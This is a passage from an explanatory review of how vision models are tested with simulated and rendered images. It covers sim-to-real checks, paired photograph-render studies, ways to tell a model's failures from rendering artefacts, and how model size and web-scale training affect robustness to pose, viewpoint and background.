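For *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) recorded a 450-metre street in Munich, rebuilt its layout in CARLA, and used Gaussian splatting to make the simulated camera's images resemble the recording. A network that steers from the front camera then drove the route at a constant 20 km/h, three times each on the real street, with the reconstructed images, and with CARLA's own images. It completed every run in the first two settings. It failed all three runs with CARLA's own images, after 20–23% of the route, so a test using only those images would have wrongly predicted failure on the real street.

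The team also measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The distance was 245.9 for CARLA's images and 37.7 for the reconstructed ones. The reconstructed images were realistic enough for the car to finish the route, but they didn't reproduce how it drives. The car was outside the expected driving corridor at 67.3% of its recorded positions, by about half a metre on average. Because the network never failed on the real street, the experiment can't show whether the reconstruction would reproduce a real failure.

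When a simulated car swerves, the simulator must also render images from places where the recording car never went. *RECAST* (2026) notes that developers usually evaluate reconstructed scenes close to the recorded viewpoints, and that image errors can affect the planner's input. It generates complete 3D vehicles from the recorded images so that they can move and turn within the scene. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates movable vehicles from a fixed background. *Apollo World* (2026), which can generate camera images from either a road layout or a reconstruction, warns that inserted objects may not match their surroundings.

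For robot arms, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared success rates in reconstructed scenes with those on the real robot. An operator used an overlay on the live camera image to place the real objects in the same starting positions as in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was at least 0.897. Such a simulator is useful for choosing the better of two policies, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the rates are equal. If the simulated rate were always half the real one, the correlation would still be 1.

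## Checking whether a failure belongs to the model or to the render

A simulator can rank two robot policies correctly and still cause individual errors that no real camera would cause, so a model that fails on one render might not fail on a matching photograph. Suppose a classifier recognises a steel mug when the lamp is beside the camera but labels it "bucket" when the lamp is behind the mug. Only the lamp moved, so moving it caused the error in this render. This doesn't show that a real lamp behind a real mug would cause the same error, or that the model was using a shortcut.

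### Five explanations for one error

A classifier that fails on a rendered mug lit from behind may be relying on a cue, such as the highlight that mugs in photographs usually have on the front. It may have trained on few mugs lit this way, although such lighting does occur. The dark side of the mug may not show enough to identify it. The 3D model may have a defect, such as steel that reflects like plastic. Or the classifier may handle this renderer's shadows poorly, whatever the object.

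| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The answer follows the cue, in photographs too | Change only the cue, and add it to other objects |
| Unfamiliar but real condition | Photographs of the same condition also fail, but the errors don't follow one cue | Make other changes that are equally unusual |
| Lost information | People fail too | Ask people to name the object |
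| Defective 3D model | This object fails, while other mugs and a photograph of the real one succeed | Swap the 3D model |
| Unfamiliar rendering style | Many objects fail, while matching photographs succeed | Render the same scene with other software |

The most informative single test is to give the vision model a photograph of the same mug in the same light. If it labels the photograph correctly, the problem probably lies in the 3D model or the rendering style. If it gets the photograph wrong too, the error can occur with real images, but the tester still has to find out why.

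The model and the render can both contribute to a failure. Light from behind may cut the decision margin from 3 to 0.2, and a small flaw in the rendered steel may then push it below zero. The model would still label the photograph correctly, so comparing labels would miss its real weakness to backlighting, which comparing the margins on the two images would reveal.

Shortcuts and unfamiliar conditions are the hardest to tell apart, because both come from the training photographs and both cause errors on real images. The model's wrong answers help distinguish them. If coffee is a shortcut for mugs, pouring coffee into a bowl should make the model more likely to label the bowl "coffee mug", which should not happen if the model was merely trained on too few photographs of mugs full of water.

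### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues checked their renders against a real studio room. They built a 3D copy of the room, using reference pictures to match its shapes and materials, and reproduced its lighting with an HDRI environment. Some objects came from YCB, a set of household objects with ready-made 3D models, and they bought and scanned others.

The researchers varied each object's position and orientation in the virtual room and selected ten renders, five that a ResNet-18 labelled correctly and five that it mislabelled. To rebuild a render, they put the real object roughly in place and used a phone app to lay a translucent copy of the render, or only its edges, over the live camera picture. They then lined up the two and took a photograph.

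The classifier was either right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Half of the renders were correct by design, so if the model were right on a share q of the photographs regardless of the render, the expected agreement would be

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

whatever the value of q. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement gets from chance (0) to perfection (1):

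κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

This is good evidence that most of the selected failures were not artefacts of rendering. It doesn't show how often the model fails in the room, because the team fixed the share of failures in the sample at one half. Suppose the 85% applies equally to renders the model gets right and renders it gets wrong, and that the model fails on 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen renders. Then it would also fail on 85 of those 100 scenes in reality, along with 135 of the other 900. The real failure rate would be 22%, compared with 10% in the random renders and 50% in the team's sample, and the renders would have revealed only 39% of the real failures. The track tests with a pedestrian dummy had a similar problem.

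Agreement here means only that the model's answers for the render and the photograph were both right or both wrong. If the model labels a mug "bucket" in the render and "pill bottle" in the photograph, that counts as agreement, although the two errors may have different causes.

Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for metallic ones such as the hammer and the drill, which fits the team's trouble with scanning metal. But each object contributed only ten photographs, so one photograph changes its score by 10 points. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that tuning materials more carefully might help, and say a larger study would be needed to confirm this.

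If this was the same mug that had a baseline accuracy of 13.4%, the good agreement suggests that the ResNet-18 also has trouble with the real object and that the low score is not mainly a rendering fault.

The check covers one old classifier in one room, and it varied only the object's position and orientation. The team did not photograph leopard-print teapots, mugs of milk or the 408 environments, so the 85% figure doesn't cover their results on texture, liquids or backgrounds. The check also doesn't show how much of the remaining 15% comes from imperfect alignment. To measure that, a tester could remove the object, put it back with the same app and photograph it again. If the model's correctness matches on only 90% of such repeats, the tester has little reason to expect a higher match between renders and photos.

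### Pairs that start from photographs

Alcorn and colleagues worked in the other direction, from photographs to renders. They found pictures of an object online, erased the object with Photoshop, and rendered a 3D model in its place, turning the model by hand until its pose matched. This gave 116 pairs of photographs and renders, 60 showing the 30 objects from the main experiments and 56 showing 17 extra objects for which they had found photographs of the exact product, such as a 2014 Mercedes coupe.

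The classifier's top label was the same for the photograph and the render in 71.43% of those 56 pairs. This is a stricter measure than the one in the studio test, because the labels themselves had to match. On average, 76% of the photograph's top five labels were among the render's top five. However, the team made these renders with the differentiable renderer and used ModernGL for the random poses, so the figures don't directly measure the realism of the images behind the headline result.

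Across the 116 pairs, the evidence is the researchers' informal judgment that most of the renders would pass for photographs if shown alone. They gave no count. A classifier may also be sensitive to fine texture that people overlook, so a render that looks real to people can still be unlike the images the model was trained on.

They then collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each of the 30 objects, and reproduced them as renders. When the object in the photograph looked unusual, the model mislabelled 98.3% of the renders. When the photograph looked like an ordinary ImageNet picture, the model labelled about 45% of the renders correctly.

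The 98.3% agreement is weak evidence that the renders matched the photographs, because Inception-v3 failed on about 97% of random poses anyway. It would probably fail on a render in an odd pose even if the render matched its photograph badly. The 45% is more informative, because it shows that the renders often lacked whatever made those ordinary-looking photographs difficult. The set contained only photographs the model got wrong, so the experiment can't show how often the model fails on a render when it gets the matching photograph right, which is what a tester most needs to know.

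The team's simplest evidence came from filming real objects rather than rendering them. The model recognised a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella in ordinary views but mislabelled them from strange angles. This shows that such failures occur outside simulation, though not how common they are.

### Paired studies from 2026

Newer studies test systems that answer questions instead of classifiers. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* checked a BMW prototype by rebuilding 53 rendered scenes in a real car. The researchers drew the scenes at random from passed and failed tests, used three people of different builds as drivers, and put a doll in the baby seat. A majority of three annotators judged that each photograph showed the same situation as its render.

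The prototype had to report 12 features, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt. In 89% of the feature-by-feature comparisons, it was either right on both images or wrong on both. But a test in this study fails if even one feature is wrong. If the disagreements fell at random, the results would match on all 12 features in only about 25% of scenes (0.89¹²). The true share depends on how often disagreements occur in the same scenes.

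Chance agreement is also higher here than in the studio test. Assuming the prototype is right about 90% of the features on both kinds of image, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and 89% would mean a kappa of only 0.39. So the 89% isn't necessarily better than Leclerc and colleagues' 85%.

Luggage behind the front seats and a black belt over a black shirt often caused disagreements, while emotion, gender and the driver's phone rarely did. The rendered belt probably blended into the shirt. Some disagreement may also come from the system, which was only a little over 90% consistent when given identical images repeatedly. To reduce this inconsistency, the researchers took the majority of three answers for each scene.

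*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether renders rank models in the same order as real photographs do. Its Blender renders imitate phone photographs of solar installations and damaged cars, including focus errors, hand shake and JPEG compression. Three questions also had real photographs: reading a tape measure (133 readings), naming the visible side of a car (117 frames) and rating damage (63 photographs). Across 22 vision-language models, the correlation between the rankings from renders and from photographs was 0.63 to 0.79, depending on the question.

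That supports using the renders to choose a model for these jobs. It doesn't confirm that any particular failure would also occur with photographs, because the photographs show different objects from the renders. Perrault and colleagues found that models described upright tape measures as tilted 75% of the time, and more often when the camera was tilted. The three questions tested with photographs don't include this one, so the most specific weakness the study found hasn't been checked on real images.

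*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports a similar pattern in street scenes. Models agreed less with people on 50 synthetic images than on 50 photographs, but they ranked in the same order on both. The synthetic images weren't paired with the photographs either, so the synthetic streets may just have been harder to judge.

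Even identical answers on a matched pair can hide a difference. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, compared 2,126 frames from KITTI, a set of recordings from a car, with frames from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives as renders. For each image, a program searched for a small, smooth change that would shift the driving network's output. They then calculated the importance of each kind of object k, such as road or building:

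c_k = total change on pixels of kind k / number of pixels of kind k

If c_k is much higher in the render than in the photograph, the network's output depends more on that kind of object in the render. The output of a network that marks drivable road depended more on cars, poles and walls in the renders than in the photographs, and less on buildings, fences and trucks. A tester could use such a list to decide which part of the simulated street to improve.

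The results for a steering network are less reliable. The program was meant to bring the output to within 0.08 of a target, but on a sample of 50 renders the median miss was 0.40. Comparing two neighbouring photographs would also be a useful control, because it would show how much the importance scores vary without any rendering.

Passing a simulated test is weaker evidence than failing one. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), 28 changes were harmless in simulation but made a physical robot leave its permitted area. These were about a third of the changes that caused physical failures.

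### What a reference scene cannot remove

Real counterparts are expensive, so many testers compare results with a rendered reference scene. Ruiz and colleagues had good reason to do this with NVD, because the ten networks they tested scored 81–87% on ImageNet photographs but 21–43% on NVD when only the first label counted.

Most of that difference is probably not a sim-to-real gap. Many NVD scenes are hard by design, and the networks often ranked "dining table" as the top label. The largest Swin's top-five accuracy was 61.4% on all NVD images but 90.5% on those with an unobstructed, full-size object. For the largest ConvNeXt, the figures were 67.6% and 93.8%. In that easy scene, unfamiliar rendering can account for at most 9.5 and 6.2 points of error for these two networks. The gap may be larger for 3D objects in general, because the team had already dropped some objects that the networks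 recognised badly.

The conserved-prediction rate leaves out scenes that a network gets wrong at the start. Whether this deals with the gap depends on whether the gap stays the same as the scene changes. If g(θ) is the accuracy lost to rendering when a factor has the value θ, then

drop on renders = drop on photographs + g(θ) − g(θ₀)

A constant penalty cancels, but one that grows with the factor doesn't. Suppose a classifier is tested on steel kettles with the lamp in front and then behind (the numbers are invented):

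| | Lamp in front | Lamp behind | Drop | Conserved-prediction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 89% |
| Renders, constant penalty of 15 points | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 87% |
| Renders, penalty rising from 15 to 35 points | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 60% |

The last column assumes that the classifier never goes from wrong to right. Renders give nearly the same result as photographs when the penalty is constant, but a growing penalty makes moving the lamp look three times as harmful as it is, and the rendered data alone would not reveal the mistake. The tester needs photographs at both lamp positions. Subtracting the drop on photographs from the drop on renders, 30 − 10, gives the 20 points that the renderer added.

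A growing penalty is plausible when the renderer handles the changed factor badly. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) examines SPEED+, a benchmark for estimating a spacecraft's orientation. Its training images come from a rasteriser that shades foil and metal with a quick formula, while a direct lamp on real foil produces hard shadow edges and overexposed pixels. The researchers varied the training images to prepare the model for harsh light. The varied images matched neither of the two sets of real images well, but they were much closer to the set with soft, diffuse light.

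The study also shows that progress on renders can fail to carry over to photographs. More data and better features reduced the average rotation error on renders from about 95 to 59 degrees. On photographs under the direct lamp, the error fell only from 117 to 114 degrees, which could be due to chance.

When a tester compares two models, even a growing penalty cancels if it is the same for both, but it may differ between them. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two robot policies in reconstructed scenes and on a real robot, and the same policy did better in both settings in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, which involved a cup, the simulator reversed the ranking by greatly overestimating one policy. That policy succeeded in 35% of real attempts but 73.75% of simulated ones, while the other succeeded in 40% of real attempts and 37.5% of simulated ones.

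Ruiz and colleagues partly checked for this problem by training the networks further on renders of objects in the reference pose. ConvNeXt kept its lead over Swin when the objects turned, so unfamiliarity with how the renders look from the front doesn't explain the lead. But the networks weren't trained on renders of the objects' backs, where a 3D model may also be less detailed. The team repeated only the rotation test after this training, so the results for occlusion, size and camera height have no such control. Training on the renders also changes the networks, so the result strictly applies only to the retrained versions.

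### People, second renderers and real photographs

To check whether a failed render still shows enough to identify the object, the tester should ask people to name it, which is the best control and a different task from judging whether the picture looks real. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, models had to identify physical errors in renders, such as a missing shadow. Three human raters scored 82.0% and the best model scored 67.8%. A model that matched the raters would still have lost 18 points, so about 14 of the 32 points the best model lost are a clear shortfall.

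People are a less consistent standard for questions of judgement. When Perrault and colleagues' raters decided whether a picture was good enough to document a job, most of them agreed with the majority of the others on only 76–92% of images. A tester should report the raters' agreement rate alongside the model's score.

Testing a model with a second renderer can help show whether it fails because the rendering style is unfamiliar. *VoLo* (2026), which describes a robot system, reports that vision tools trained on real images often failed to find mugs, plates and baskets in scenes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator with simple graphics. The same tools worked in Isaac Sim, which uses path tracing. The paper attributes the failures to the renderer because they also occurred in two other sets of MuJoCo scenes. That seems likely, but the objects and rooms also differed between the two simulators.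 A stricter test would render the same scene in both programs, with the same camera, object and lamp.

Checking against a second renderer also misses some errors. If both programs load a mug with the wrong material, the mug will look wrong in both images. Two rasterisers may also share the same approximations, so it's better to pair a rasteriser with a path tracer.

An image generator can provide another style with less work. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026) uses one to change the appearance of simulated scenes while keeping their geometry and labels, so that any difference in results comes from appearance. But the generators in the BMW study sometimes moved the driver's arms or the camera. A simpler method that only transferred the style of a photograph raised agreement with the real car by 2.6%. The study suggests that things hard to see in real photographs also became hard to see in the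 altered renders.

A correct answer can also depend on the renderer. After training on renders from the physical-errors benchmark, LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, scored 64.0% on new scenes, 52.4% when the objects, materials and lighting were also new, and 40.8% when the errors were made in a different way. For example, a tester can make a shadow point in the wrong direction by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from another render. Both methods produce the same error in the scene but leave different traces in the pixels, and the model had evidently learned some of those traces. Any tester who trains a model on renders should therefore hold out a way of making the change as well as some of the objects.

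For pose, photographs of objects from all sides can replace the renderer. The turntable images by Borji and colleagues and the MIRO photographs both include the rear views that ordinary collections lack. If a model fails on the backs of real microwaves as often as on rendered ones, the 3D models are probably not the cause. CO3D, a collection of videos filmed around objects, also provides camera positions and reconstructed shapes.

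Paired collections include a 3D copy of the real scene. *RenderBench* (2026), made to test programs that turn renders into realistic video, pairs real videos with editable 3D copies. It describes the earlier Aria Digital Twin data as unusually accurate in matching real recordings to synthetic ones. With such data, a tester can check that a model gives the same answer on the original video and its unedited copy before moving a lamp or hiding an object. The edited copy has no matching real footage, so this check covers only the unedited scene.

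### Evidence to collect before calling a failure a shortcut

The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so a tester can stop as soon as one fails.

1. The model recognises the object in several easy renders, including some that played no part in choosing it.
2. The failed render differs from a successful one only in the suspected factor, and the error remains when the tester renders it again with different random noise.
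3. People can name the object in the failed render.
4. The error occurs with several 3D models from the same category.
5. The error remains when different software renders the same scene.
6. Photographs of both the reference scene and the changed scene show a similar drop.
7. The suspected cue usually accompanies the label in the training data. If nobody can inspect that data, this remains an assumption.
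8. Changing only the cue moves the answer in the predicted direction, and adding the cue to a different object attracts the label.
9. An equally unusual change that leaves the cue alone does less harm.

A failure that passes checks 1 to 6 is a real weakness of the model, whatever its cause. Calling it a shortcut is justified only if it also passes checks 7 to 9.

Leclerc and colleagues' experiment with coffee, milk and water passes check 7 and the first half of check 8. But the team used only one mug, which had a poor baseline score. They did not try coffee in a bowl or photograph the real mug with different liquids. The photographs would be easy to add, because the team ran the experiment in the virtual copy of their own studio.

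## Whether larger models and web-scale training close the gaps

Many of the failures described so far occurred in networks with tens of millions of parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on about a million photographs. Newer models are often much larger, and their web-scale pretraining uses hundreds of millions or billions of internet images. They generally do better on rendered tests, but the improvement varies by scene factor, and it is hard to tell which change in training caused it.

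### Size, amount, variety and method

A new model usually has more parameters than an old one and trains on more images, which show more kinds of things. The training method usually differs too, for example by using captions instead of category labels, or no labels at all. To isolate the effect of one of these four changes, someone has to train two models that differ in nothing else. That is expensive at web scale, so researchers mostly compare models that others have released, which tend to differ in all four ways at once. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) compared 31 released models in *PoseBench* and warn that their results don't separate the effect of training method from the effects of data, computing budget and image augmentation.

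The networks that Ruiz and colleagues tested in 2022 are better matched than most. The table gives the percentage of all NVD images for which the correct label was among each network's top five predictions.

| Parameters | Training photographs | ConvNeXt | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | ImageNet-1k | 46.7 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | ImageNet-1k | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| 88–89 million | ImageNet-1k | 50.2 | 45.2 |
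| 88–89 million | ImageNet-22k | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| 197–198 million | ImageNet-22k | 67.6 | 61.4 |

Tripling the network's size with the same data added 3.5 points for ConvNeXt and 4.1 for Swin. Switching to ImageNet-22k at the same size added 8.7 and 11.4 points. But ImageNet-22k has both more photographs (about 14 million, up from about one million) and more categories (some 22,000, up from 1,000), so these gains could come from either or both. Training a network on one million photographs drawn from all 22,000 categories would help separate the two effects.

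On average, the conserved-prediction rate also rose with model size and training data for every factor in NVD, but not steadily. When only the first label counts, the 89-million-parameter ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-1k scored 23.5%, below the 27.7% of the 50-million-parameter one.

### Thirty-eight networks and 17 tilted objects

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested a much wider range of networks. They rendered 17 objects, such as a forklift and a park bench, turning each around one axis at a time. They used only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright. Turning the objects more than 10 degrees from upright lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5 points, ranging from 14.5 for the best of the 38 networks to 45.5 for the worst.

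Comparing two of the networks comes close to isolating the effect of size. Both are EfficientNets trained on the same 300 million photographs with the same method, Noisy Student. The one with 480 million parameters performed best of all 38 networks. The one with 66 million did about as well as many networks trained on far fewer photographs, so it was apparently too small to benefit from the extra data.

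More data did not guarantee a better result for large networks either. The SWAG models were trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, and the larger ones had more parameters than the winning EfficientNet, but none of them beat it. Abbas and Deny suggest augmentation as a possible reason, since the EfficientNet's Noisy Student training randomly rotates and shears the photographs, while SWAG training only crops and flips them.

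This kind of augmentation can rotate a photograph of a tank in its own plane, but it can't show the tank's underside. The EfficientNets were very robust when the whole picture rotated, but less so when the object turned towards or away from the camera. When the object turned this way, every network did worst at 90 degrees.

The team also rotated the objects around all three axes and resized them in the same images. Accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with upright objects. For most networks, the success rate under rotation multiplied by the success rate under resizing was a good predictor of the success rate under both. Where this holds, a network that improves on either change should also improve on the combination.

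Abbas and Deny also tested networks on real objects, using about 10,000 frames from the CO3D videos. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same ten categories. Four networks trained on very large datasets, two of them CLIP models, lost almost no accuracy. However, the videos are an easier test than the renders, because someone walking around an object such as a bench seldom films it from underneath.

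### People and models on 96 rotated objects

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people alongside the models. The team rendered one 3D model for each of 51 ImageNet categories, upright and in 180 random orientations, on a blank background. They ran the large EfficientNet on every render and kept one upright view of each object, one rotated view that the network labelled correctly and one that it mislabelled. Six objects had no mislabelled view, so the final set contained 147 images, 96 of them rotated.

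People and models chose between two labels for each image. The wrong label was the EfficientNet's wrong answer or, where it had been right, usually its second guess. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of coloured noise then followed to interrupt further processing. They later saw the same images with no time limit and took two seconds on average.

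| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best of five vision-only networks | 100% | 70.1% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Average of the five vision-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
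| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The vision-only networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on renders within 10 degrees of upright, so unfamiliarity with renders doesn't explain their low scores elsewhere.

Guessing alone gives 50% on this test, so the scores flatter everyone. If a model knows the answer for a share k of the images and guesses on the rest, its score p is k + (1 − k)/2, and therefore

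k = 2p − 1

By this formula, SWAG knew the answer for 40% of the rotated objects and Gemini 1.5 Flash for 95%.

Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that choosing images with a neural network may bias the test against neural networks. The EfficientNet had failed on 45 of the 96 rotated images, or 47%, whereas they put its failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. The five vision-only networks averaged 80.0% on the rotated images it got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur among random poses gives

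0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 = 76.3%

instead of 67.1%. People still scored nearly 100% on the easier group, so the selection exaggerates the gap but doesn't create it. The wrong options add a further bias that the weighting can't remove, because each was a label that another network had found tempting.

When people had only 40 milliseconds to look, they did no better than SWAG, but they made different mistakes. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while people mostly recognised it. People struggled with some jellyfish that the networks recognised, and may have seen only an outline that would also fit a lampshade. The vision-only networks' errors were much more like one another's than like people's.

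The success of the two Gemini models is hard to explain. Their training data may have included more images of rotated objects, or these particular 3D models, which were available online. They also received the two labels along with the image, as people did in the untimed test, and could check each label against it, whereas the vision-only networks compared their existing scores for the two categories. But GPT-4o and Claude received the labels in the same way and did worse, so receiving the labels isn't enough by itself to explain Gemini's success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash are 35 points apart, although both are from the same year and were trained on web-scale data.

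The test used too few images for the 1.2-point gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and people to be meaningful. All the chat models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and newer generations have replaced them.

### Viewpoint tests since then

*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, a master's thesis by Leinberger (August 2026), used Unreal Engine 5 to vary camera position, material, light colour, background and fog. Some renders look very odd, because the materials include glass and camouflage and the lights include red and green. Most of the tests labelled a render by finding the ImageNet photographs with the most similar features. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last column, any label from the right broad group counts as correct, such as "beer bottle" for any bottle.

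| Model | ImageNet photographs | Renders | Renders, broad group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 81.1 | 38.6 | 52.7 |
| DINOv3, large | 83.3 | 38.3 | 51.3 |
| CLIP, base | 67.1 | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| DINOv1, small | 68.6 | 7.3 | 12.0 |

The large DINO models, which learn from images without labels, did about five times as well as ResNet-50. Neither label-free training nor web-scale data alone explains this. DINOv1 also learned without labels, and CLIP trained on 400 million captioned images, but the smaller versions of both did no better, or barely better, than ResNet-50. Similarly, only the larger of the two EfficientNets benefited much from the data.

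Image resolution is another possible cause. DINOv2 received images 518 pixels wide, while most of the other models received images 224 pixels wide, and higher resolution helps when an object is small in the frame. But DINOv3 did almost as well at 256 pixels, so resolution can't account for much of the gap. Leinberger calls one effect of model size an anomaly. On renders in plain colours, the base version of DINOv3 scored 8.2% and the large version 36.6%, although they are only 4 points apart on photographs.

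All the models had trouble when the camera looked straight down, as the networks in NVD did.

The nine vision models that Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. The team trained a simple classifier on each model's features and measured its accuracy on views that were unstable and looked unfamiliar. On renders of household products, the four largest models scored 82–90% on these views and the five smaller ones 73–78%. More data at a similar size made less difference. DINO and DINOv2 both have just under 90 million parameters, but DINO was trained on ImageNet and DINOv2 on 142 million images. DINOv2 was 2.9 points more accurate than DINO on stable views but 2.0 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

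That comparison tested each model on its own most unstable 3% of views. It therefore measures how much accuracy each model loses on those views, but not whether one model has fewer unstable views than another. On real CO3D videos, the accuracy loss for unfamiliar views ranged from 0.8 points for SigLIP to 21.5 points for DeiT III, a much smaller network trained on ImageNet.

Large models trained on enough data have closed much of the viewpoint gap in naming objects, the best of them by 2024. The improvement doesn't extend to every model trained on web images or to views from directly above. It is also less clear for tasks beyond naming, such as the judgements of progress in *PROGRESSLM*.

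### A small model that matches a giant

On one measure of viewpoint, size hardly seems to matter. Yeasmin and colleagues tested whether a model's features record an object's pose. For each of 125 objects they had 162 renders in known poses. They gave the model a photograph of the object, ranked the renders by how closely their features matched the photograph's, and checked whether those in similar poses came first. If a render's pose differs from the true one by d degrees, its relevance is

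rel = 1 − d/180

The score adds up the relevance of the top five renders, with less weight for lower places, and divides by the same sum for the best possible ranking:

score = Σ [relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / Σ [rel*ᵢ / log₂(i + 1)], for i = 1 to 5

where rel* is the relevance in the ideal order. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random one scores well above 0, because even a render that is 90 degrees off has a relevance of 0.5. The formula takes symmetry into account, so turning a plain bowl on its base doesn't count as an error.

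The smallest DINOv3, with 21 million parameters, scored 0.777 on 20,042 photographs, and the largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion, scored 0.771. The difference is too small to show that the smaller model is better, and the team could not distinguish the leading models in its tests. But the smaller model did just as well with about a fiftieth of the parameters. The two models were also trained differently, so size may still matter when everything else is equal.

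A high score on this test doesn't mean that a model's labels stay the same when the object turns. A classifier that ignored pose completely would give a mug the same features from every side and never change its label, but it would rank the 162 renders no better than chance. Pose matters for a robot that has to grasp the mug by its handle, but not for a program that sorts holiday pictures. DINOv2 did well in this test and also led Leinberger's labelling test, so a model can have both abilities.

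The models' scores differed more when the query was a photograph than when it was another render. Using the network's last layer, the average scores of the ten model families ranged from 0.841 to 0.932 with renders and from 0.524 to 0.736 with photographs. CLIP fell from 0.904 to 0.634 and DINOv2 only from 0.932 to 0.736, so a test on renders alone would have made the two look nearly equal.

### CLIP models factor by factor

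*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares 84 CLIP models with 127 classifiers trained without captions. It tests them on ImageNet photographs labeled with what is unusual about each one, such as the pose or the background. For each factor, it reports effective robustness, a measure from Taori and colleagues of how far a model's accuracy is above or below the trend predicted from its standard accuracy. A CLIP model can therefore be below the trend for pose and still classify unusual poses more accurately than an older network with lower standard accuracy.

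CLIP models were above the trend on six of the ten factors: object too small, object too large, colour, shape, texture and subcategory. They were below it on pose and partial views, and about level with it on background. The photographs are unpaired, so an unusual pose may come with an unusual background.

In the same study, CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION, a web collection, lie on a single trend line. Adding more images of the same kind therefore raises accuracy on unusual poses only about as much as overall accuracy would predict. Changing the source of the data moves the line, much as the mix of images mattered in Madan and colleagues' tests. Models trained on LAION did better on unusual shapes, and those trained on OpenAI's own collection did better on poses and backgrounds.

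Training method matters too, and a method that protects against one problem may make another worse. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP models given extra training to resist tiny, deliberate pixel changes did worse than ordinary CLIP on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A and on objects with a misleading word stuck to them. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall. None of these tests varies pose, light or background separately.

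*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots, sorts visual difficulties into material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry, following the equation behind path tracing. Vision-language models either answer multiple-choice questions about synthetic and real images or locate objects in them. Wu and colleagues found that different factors harm different abilities, such as recognition, reasoning and planning, and that average accuracy often hides this. They also built a system that detects the difficulty, edits the image to reduce it, and then answers the question. This system was more robust on the hardest images, so some of the failures can be repaired without a larger model.

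### Background

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) tried to separate errors caused by reliance on the background from other errors in 18 CLIP-type models. The method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from the model, and measures how much the match between the image and the predicted label weakens. If the patches that matter most lie outside the object, the method attributes the error to the background.

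They first applied this to an existing test that divides animal photographs into easy and hard backgrounds. One CLIP model mislabelled 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard one, but the background caused only 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard one. Most of the rest were confusions between similar animals, so the drop in accuracy was a poor measure of reliance on background.

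Agarwal and colleagues then used an image generator to put objects from 33 ImageNet categories into 20 new settings. Because the results are edited photographs, the generator may also have altered the objects. The last column of the table shows errors driven by the background as a percentage of all images, which is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors driven by the background.

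| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by background | Such errors, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
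| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |

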